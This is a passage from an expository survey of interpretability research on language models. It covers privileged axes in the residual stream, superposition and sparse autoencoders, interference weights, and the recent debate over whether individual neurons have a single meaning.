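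Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each algorithm. Adam produced a kurtosis more than 100 above that of a bell curve. Gradient descent with momentum stayed at the bell curve's value throughout, although it needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent in small GPT-2 models. Because gradient descent had also learned less well, they built a version of Adam that keeps its running averages in rotated coordinates. This version removed the outliers without making the models worse.

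Training with Adam singles out some axes, although a model does not need them to predict well. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input text, and they suspect that these coordinates are by-products of Adam that represent no property of the input. An axis like that is statistically privileged but has no meaning that a reader could use to label it.

### How much the residual axes mean

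A better test is whether separately trained models give their axes similar roles. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues ran this test on 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Pythia, a series of small open models made for research. They recorded each model's residual stream on 627 sentences. For every coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the single best-correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. Finally, they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure, which should make no difference if the axes are arbitrary.

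They also matched the coordinates to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, which came in two sets:

| Target of the comparison | Average correlation, model's own axes | Average correlation, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are tiny but very consistent. The models' own axes did better in all 12 comparisons between models, and for all 12 models in both brain comparisons. They were also better on average, by 0.018 to 0.054, at tracking linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant.

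de Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that would match each target best. It did far better than the models' own axes on other models and on linguistic properties, and somewhat better on the brain data. They therefore call the axes partially canonical. For someone drawing a diagram, the second word matters less than the first. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation, and most of that survives when a random rotation scrambles the axes. The typical coordinate of the stream is hardly more deserving of a label than a random direction.

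The small preference for a model's own axes comes mostly from training. Across five sizes of Pythia, the advantage of these axes over random ones averaged 0.003 before training, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 after training. The Adam optimizer is one plausible cause. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate that gets most of its input from a few neurons might take on their roles, but they have not tested this.

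### Two training runs, two sets of axes

If the axes are mostly arbitrary, two training runs that start from different random numbers (seeds) should represent much the same content along different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's stream and applied it to the others. The score was the share of variation the autoencoder reproduced, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. Across layers, the mean score on the other models ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and it was negative in the deeper layers. After a single rotation, fitted to a sample of activations, the mean score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

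The fitted rotations looked like random ones. A standard measure of how far a rotation is from leaving its input unchanged should average 32.00 for random rotations of 512 numbers, and McCann measured 31.99. Also allowing the axes to be reordered helped only as much as chance would predict. These results do not rule out partially canonical axes, because a preference that raises a correlation by only 0.01 or 0.02 would barely show up in such a test.

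The recovered scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they seem. In a much smaller model that McCann studied alongside Pythia, the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same average and overall spread as the activations. A good score after rotation may therefore show only that the two models' activations have a similar overall shape. In a harder test, McCann checked whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both models. The average correlation rose from below 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Rotation therefore accounts for a good part of the difference between seeds, but far from all of it. These results all come from very small models.

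Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found a similar split in two 125-million-parameter models trained from different seeds. Oskin aligned the models using their final matrices, which score the vocabulary and agreed well ($R^2 = 0.81$). In earlier layers, the two models' directions for the same concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about as far apart as unrelated directions. When the measurement was repeated within one model, the directions differed by around 20 degrees.

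Oskin also showed that a researcher can pick the axes. Oskin drew a set of axes at random and, during training, penalised the model when its activations were correlated across them. Seven of eight runs trained successfully, and all seven adopted the prescribed axes. Their scores on two language benchmarks stayed in the normal range, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5. This is evidence against the idea that a language model needs particular axes in its residual stream.

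Some directions have a meaning that does not depend on the choice of axes. The final matrix assigns each token a direction, and the stream's alignment with that direction contributes to the token's score. These directions keep their meaning under rotation because they rotate with the stream. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) used the direction of the token about to be predicted as a reference point in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. After setting that direction aside, Guda disturbed the directions in which prompts differed most, and the output changed at once. Disturbing the next most variable group of directions changed the text only some tokens later.

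### When the geometry changes too

Researchers can describe a network without relying on coordinates by using its representational geometry, meaning which inputs produce similar activations. They often multiply the activations for two inputs entry by entry and add up the results, then repeat this for every pair of inputs to make a table of similarities. Rotating the activations doesn't change the table, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. But the table can change a great deal under other changes that leave the network's output the same, such as rescaling a neuron's activation and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate.

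Suppose one neuron has activations 1, 1 and 0 on inputs A, B and C, and a second has 1, 0 and 1. The similarity of A and B, measured by the dot product, is 1, and so is that of A and C. If we triple the first neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by three, its activations become 3, 3 and 0. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the similarity of A and B rises to 9, while that of A and C stays at 1.

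Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes that preserve the function can alter the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. An added neuron has no effect on the function if its outgoing weights are zero or if it belongs to a group whose outputs cancel, but it still affects the similarity table. Copying the neuron or scaling it up increases that effect.

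With enough spare neurons, such additions can outweigh everything else. Theiss and colleagues proved this for ReLU and related activation functions, provided that none of the test inputs lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. For any reference table of similarities, such as one from brain recordings, the same function can be implemented with one set of weights whose table correlates almost perfectly with the reference, and with another whose table has an almost perfect negative correlation. For ten inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. The highest and lowest achievable correlations are the same for every function, so a high similarity score alone is no evidence that two networks compute the same thing.

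The proof is about which weights exist, but training does not select among them at random. Theiss and colleagues showed that a preference for small weights can make the geometry unique again. Among all weights that give the same function, those with the smallest sum of squares include no neurons without an effect, since such neurons would add to the sum without changing the output. Under certain further conditions, these weights all give the same similarity table, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which favors this solution but doesn't guarantee that the model reaches it. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, with their many layers and attention heads. Still, it is a reason to ask how the weights were produced before drawing strong conclusions from which inputs look alike.

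Even after these drastic changes, each kink that the function needs still comes from at least one neuron in every equivalent version of the ReLU networks that Theiss and colleagues analysed. A diagram with one box for each of these kinks, ignoring how strongly the neurons are active, would have the same boxes for every version.

### Which parts a diagram can name

A known rotation converts any rotated version of the residual stream into any other, just as a line of algebra converts the stacked form of an attention layer into separate heads, so the versions are not rival explanations of the model. But the freedom to rotate rules out a picture that gives every coordinate of the stream its own box and label, because those boxes would depend on how the file stores the model. Training adds a slight preference for some coordinates, but it is much too weak to justify the boxes.

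The architecture supplies neurons as a list of parts, fixed except for order, scale and redundant copies, so a diagram can use the same list for every input. A single neuron can still respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, the parts have to be directions instead, and researchers must find these directions before they can label them. A space with 4,096 axes has room for far more than 4,096 directions.

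## How a network can hold more features than it has dimensions

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A model could still represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Researchers proposed this idea to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

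Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about how many features a layer represents and at what angles. Either can occur without the other. The residual stream has no neurons, but it could contain superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of polysemantic neurons without superposition. Two features lie along the axes of two neurons, so each neuron tracks one feature. If we turn both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and turning them back recovers the original arrangement.

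Training can also directly favour a polysemantic neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron has two meanings and is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

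### Three arrows in a plane

To see how superposition works, take three features and a layer with only two dimensions. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer's state is the sum of the arrows of the active features. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow and applying ReLU. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5.

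| Active features | Sum of arrows | Readouts | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the readout is exact because ReLU removes the interference on the other two. With two active, each appears at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and no readout could distinguish this state from one with no active features.

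If each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together only about 0.03% of the time. The alternative, giving two features their own axes and dropping the third, causes an error whenever the third is active, which is 1% of the time. If active features always have the value 1, the average squared error is 0.01 when one feature is dropped, compared with about 0.00015 for the three arrows.

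Rarity matters because the two errors shrink at different rates as features become rarer. If each feature is active with probability $p$, dropping one gives an error of $p$, while the arrows give an error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Making the features ten times rarer cuts the first error by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of about a hundred. For features active half the time, the arrows give the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5.

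### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be perpendicular to one another. If we allow the dot product of any two unit-length directions to be as large as $\varepsilon$, positive or negative, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. To see this, draw the directions at random. Any two of them overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, and $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs. It is therefore possible to find at least

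$$N \approx e^{\,n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions with no pair over the limit. For 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, which means angles between 84 and 96 degrees, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Raising the limit to 0.2 guarantees about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

Small overlaps can add up. If 50 features are active and each overlaps by 0.1 with a feature that is off, the readout of the inactive feature could reach 5, even though an active feature should read only 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially many features, and a fixed linear map can read them back, if only a few are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, the required width grows almost with the square of the number of features active together, but only with the logarithm of the total number.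 A layer's width therefore limits how many features it can handle at once much more than how many it can store, so it sets no useful limit on the number of boxes a diagram would need.

### The toy models of 2022

Nobody has the true list of features in a language model, which makes superposition hard to verify there. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by inventing the features themselves. Each input was a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

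$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the arrow for feature $i$, so the three-arrow example is this network with $b = 0$. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers assigned to each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The first experiment used 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. A version without ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, starting with the less important ones. At first it put two features in opposite directions on one line, and as they became rarer still, it used other arrangements. A negative $b$ helped by cancelling small positive overlaps, although it also weakened the signals.

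Elhage and colleagues then gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is the feature's arrow scaled to length 1. For the three arrows this is $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. When the researchers made the features rarer, the fractions did not fall smoothly. They clustered at 3/4 (four features arranged as a tetrahedron in three dimensions), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions). The researchers suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

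"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. A network with 40 neurons was trained to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would cover only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the trained network used the same neurons for several features and represented more features than it had neurons.

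Later experiments, which Shi and colleagues review, show that this outcome depends on the details of training. In 2025, a network with 50 neurons seemed to apply ReLU separately to 100 features, doing better than it could have by handling 50 perfectly and ignoring the rest. A 2026 follow-up found that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of features in the task and disappeared without it. When another study used a loss that gives more weight to large errors, such as the fourth power of the error, the network did share its neurons among all 100 features. Language models are trained with yet another loss, so these toy results don't automatically apply to them.

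The toy models of 2022 mostly used features that occur independently, but real features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, overlap between them can strengthen the signal. Networks trained on such data arrange related features in clusters and circles like those in real language models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of five features, "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails", in three dimensions. The rock-paper-scissors features overlap with one another, as do the coin-toss features, but there is no overlap between the two games. This pattern would arise if the first three features were arrows in a plane and the other two pointed in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Someone who treated all overlap as noise would miss this grouping by game.

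### Interference weights

Superposition affects the connections in a diagram as well as its parts. Suppose a network with the three arrows only has to pass each feature on unchanged. The ideal diagram has three lines, one from each feature to itself. The actual weights between features are

$$W^\top W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

which add six lines that have no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They are real in the sense that they affect what the network computes, but they exist only because features share dimensions, and they either make no difference to the network's performance or make it worse.

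Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference weights. One compares each weight with the weight that an ideal network would have if it did not need to compress. The other measures how removing the weight changes the loss. They trained two copies of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each from a different seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. Dropping all the small weights would remove the interference in this model, but not in a more realistic toy model, where some interference weights were as large as useful ones.

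Testing every weight separately is impractical in a large model. Ten million features have $10^{14}$ possible connections between them, and Olah and colleagues worry that a full description may need billions of features. They describe their results as very preliminary, but suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to a diagram that holds for every input. Anthropic had turned to diagrams of single prompts largely to avoid this problem.

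Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, not features from a learned list, so it can't be an error in extracting features.

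The team then wrote out all the connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from around 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million connections. Better detection of interference would not make the diagram readable, because almost half of a random sample of connections slightly improved the predictions on average. In the units the team used, even a one-layer model has far too many useful connections to show in a readable diagram. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would look sparser in different units.

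### How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition

If a model uses superposition, each of its activations is roughly a sum of a few arrows from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn it from a large collection of recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a strength $f_i$ for each entry on the list, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$, each of length 1:

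$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned numbers, as are the directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the entries:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter sums and larger errors.

The penalty is necessary because a long list allows many exact reconstructions. Suppose the list consists of the three arrows and the activation is (0.5, 0.87). This equals $w_1 + w_2$, but it also equals $2w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3$, because the three arrows add up to zero. The total strength is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the correct answer. But if the list had a fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87), that entry alone could represent the pair with a total strength of 1. This is one reason different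 sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model.

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and lists of 512 to 131,072 entries. Stronger methods exist, but the team feared they might recover features that the model itself can't access, because finding the sparsest exact description is too hard in general for the model to be doing it. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is similar in form to an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

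### Evidence from real language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looked for superposition in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. It treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the token's row in the final matrix as that feature's direction. The paper's toy model predicted that the average squared overlap between directions and the part of the loss that depends on width would both be proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The overlaps roughly followed the prediction, and that part of the loss fell as $1/m^{0.91}$.

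This is good evidence that the final matrix gives more tokens their own directions than it has dimensions, though that was almost inevitable with a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens and a width of a few thousand. Random directions would also produce the $1/m$ pattern, since the squared overlap of two random directions averages exactly $1/m$. The match with the loss is more informative, although other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues did not measure the middle layers, where the model would have to represent features such as "the subject is singular".

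For the middle layers, most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that many of the features these autoencoders find have a clearer single meaning than individual neurons do, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. These results support the idea that meaningful directions need not line up with neurons. They don't establish that there are more features than dimensions, because researchers choose the number of features before training. The standard tests for autoencoders are also not very demanding. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests.

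Counting features also requires deciding what counts as one feature. Researchers have found language models whose activations for the months lie in order around a circle. The circle could be a single two-dimensional feature, with no superposition. But as Shi and colleagues point out, it could also be twelve correlated one-dimensional features in superposition, squeezed into two dimensions.

To demonstrate superposition in a middle layer, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, each to a stated accuracy, and then show by intervention that the model uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Superposition was meant to explain polysemanticity, but the case for it is weakest there. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model it causes, and Cammarata argued in 2026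 that it was the wrong explanation for messy neurons.

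## Whether a single neuron has one meaning

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. After 2020 it became the standard example of a neuron that nobody could describe with a single label.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI used a language model to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early model. By the project's most generous measure, it could interpret about 1.7% of them. The same year, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons from the one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

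Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the early evidence and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as one job.

### Causes, effects and jobs

The oldest way to decide what a neuron means is to look at what makes it fire. If the texts or images that activate it most strongly share a subject, researchers conclude that it has one meaning. That conclusion can depend on which texts they search, as the BERT study found, and on how well they spot a shared subject.

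Another way to interpret a neuron is to look at its effect. Whatever input activates it, the neuron adds a multiple of the same output vector to the residual stream. But that vector could represent several things, so a neuron might add both "plural" and "Korean" every time it fires.

A researcher can also ask what job the neuron does within a circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. By this standard, whether two firings count as the same job depends on those other neurons, not on how similar the texts are.

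The gated neurons in most recent models add a complication, because their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Suppose the sum inside the gate, $u$, is 3, so that the gate is open. If the other weighted sum, $v$, is 2, the activation $h$ is about 5.7, and if $v$ is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds $hw$ to the stream, where $w$ is its output vector, so the negative activation pushes the stream in exactly the opposite direction. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs of a neuron's activation separately, as two poles. (A positive activation can also come from two negative numbers. With $u = -3$ and $v = -2$, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.28.)

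### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

Cammarata had seen the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before spending a few seconds considering what single thing they might show. They shared a V shape, which both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car can contain. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

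People can usually find a link between two things if they look hard enough, so a new label should have to predict something. Unlike "cat or car", "V shape" gives a reason to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table. But the old description isn't simply wrong. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

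The stronger evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data. In the improved version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of room, because the smallest versions should then have done so the most.

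*Zoom In* offered one circuit as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so the network was not storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of that kind. This evidence comes from image models and doesn't settle how language models store information.

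For the mixed neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes an explanation called recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron acquires new triggers that resemble its existing ones, then others that resemble those. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no short label describes what the first and last triggers have in common.

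Other neurons seem to have several meanings only because the researcher can't read the input. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on encoded web addresses. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr".

### From 1.7% to 90%

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Audits of other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, gave similar results.

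The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out. They come from different models and different standards, and the first counts neurons while the second counts poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron. Counting poles is the easier test. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and many of those could have two unrelated jobs.

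Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. This is a better comparison because the model has not changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the judgement of what counts as one meaning is a much bigger source of doubt.

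IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but thought that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. The "iy" neuron shows why people can disagree about this. Someone interested in how the neuron developed can reasonably call it one growing concept, but predicting when it will fire requires at least two descriptions, one for the letters and one for the phrase.

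Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold, the depth of the layer and what the researcher counts as one thing, and warns against taking it as precise. Weak activations make a particularly large difference. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If the researcher considers only strong activations, Cammarata says, closer to 97% of poles are free of arbitrary mixtures, though this figure comes from small samples.

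The Titanic neuron also shows how explaining a neuron only by what makes it fire can go wrong. An automated tool assigned the neuron several unrelated functions because the tool used only the text before each firing, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat".

### Whether the weak activations matter

Leaving weak activations out of a neuron's label would be a mistake if they accounted for a large share of a model's computation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is one of the paper's authors.

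The model is a mixture of experts. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 that fired most strongly and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so a loss of 2.00 would become about 2.06. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

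This result is weaker than it first appears for two reasons. First, each layer has a shared expert that runs for every token, and the test left it untouched. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule when the shared expert is included. Second, the loss is an average. It would also rise by 2.9% if it stayed the same on 99 tokens out of 100 and almost quadrupled on the other one, so weak activations could matter a great deal in a few rare situations with little effect on the test result.

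Tigges and colleagues then asked how many functions a neuron's strong firings serve. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped firings with similar traces into what they call modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The rest have several modes, but few enough to list.

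This is a looser standard than shared subject matter, and Tigges and colleagues say they treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. It also seems the right standard for a diagram of how a model works. If the same earlier neurons lead to the same later ones, one box with one set of lines is accurate, however odd the collection of texts looks. But the standard doesn't eliminate the problem, and they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

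The paper's tests of descriptions bear most directly on Nanda's complaint, because a description that is too loose should fail to predict anything. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which another model then used in three ways:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off does some damage to the model's predictions, and putting the simulated values in its place undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
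- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The new texts are impressive because a vague or accidental label would be unlikely to produce a record activation. They show that the description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but not everything that does. A description could also reach 95% accuracy while missing a second meaning. Suppose half of the test passages make the neuron fire, and 3% of those do so because of a second, unrelated meaning. A description that misses this meaning completely loses only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Using random text for comparison also makes the test easier, since distinguishing passages about Colorado from random ones takes much less precision than distinguishing them from passages about Utah.

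### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at the effects of a neuron's firing instead of its causes. Their study, part of Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined three reasons researchers had abandoned neurons: a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

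An output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so reading it requires some way of turning it into words. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. It starts from a measurement of how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ moves the stream at the final layer. The average over many texts and positions is a matrix, $J_\ell$. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every token, a neuron that adds $hw$ changes the scores by roughly

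$$U J_\ell\,(h w)$$

The tokens whose scores rise most give a reading of what the neuron contributed.

An example with a stream of two numbers shows why $J_\ell$ is needed. Suppose a neuron adds (0, 2), and the later layers on average turn a change of $(a, b)$ into $(a + b,\ b)$. The final stream then changes by (2, 2). If the direction for "John" is (1, 0) and the direction for "Mary" is (1, −1), the neuron raises the score of "John" by 2 and leaves the score of "Mary" unchanged. Applying $U$ directly to (0, 2) would incorrectly give changes of 0 for "John" and −2 for "Mary".

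The clearest example in the study is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It contributes "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what makes it fire, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, since hacking software and the New Testament have little to do with each other, but its effect is the same in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires, of the kind that much of the earlier research relied on, doesn't mention John.

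The example also shows why poles matter. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds a positive multiple of $-w$. Someone who applied the J-lens to $w$ itself would find a vector that makes "John" less likely.

"John" may not be a single meaning, though, because the tool and the evangelist share only a name. A box labelled "adds John" would describe the neuron's effect correctly, but a reader would still need a list of the contexts in which the neuron fires. Because the J-lens expresses everything in tokens, it will also tend to make a neuron look unified wherever two uses share a word. It could easily miss contributions that don't favour any particular word, such as a signal that the current clause is nearly over. And since $J_\ell$ is an average, it may misdescribe what a neuron does in an unusual context.

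Despite these limits, the main result is good evidence that concepts aren't packed arbitrarily into neurons' outputs. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap (2026) sampled in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arbitrary packing would probably make that rate much higher, because a neuron adds its whole output vector whenever it fires. If the vector combined the directions for two unrelated concepts, both would enter the stream at every strong firing. The result leaves open how many unrelated situations can activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap accordingly describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

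Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a vector means the same thing at different depths by moving the outputs of neurons to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which fits the architecture, since all layers share one stream. A researcher who has worked out what a direction stands for in one layer can therefore usually keep the label in the next, although this doesn't make the stream's individual coordinates any more meaningful.

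### Neurons against learned dictionaries

If neurons have well-defined jobs, a small group of them should be enough to account for a simple behaviour. Arora and colleagues showed in January 2026 that circuits made of neurons had come out much larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features mostly because of how researchers compared them. The size difference in earlier research had suggested that a small group of neurons was not enough.

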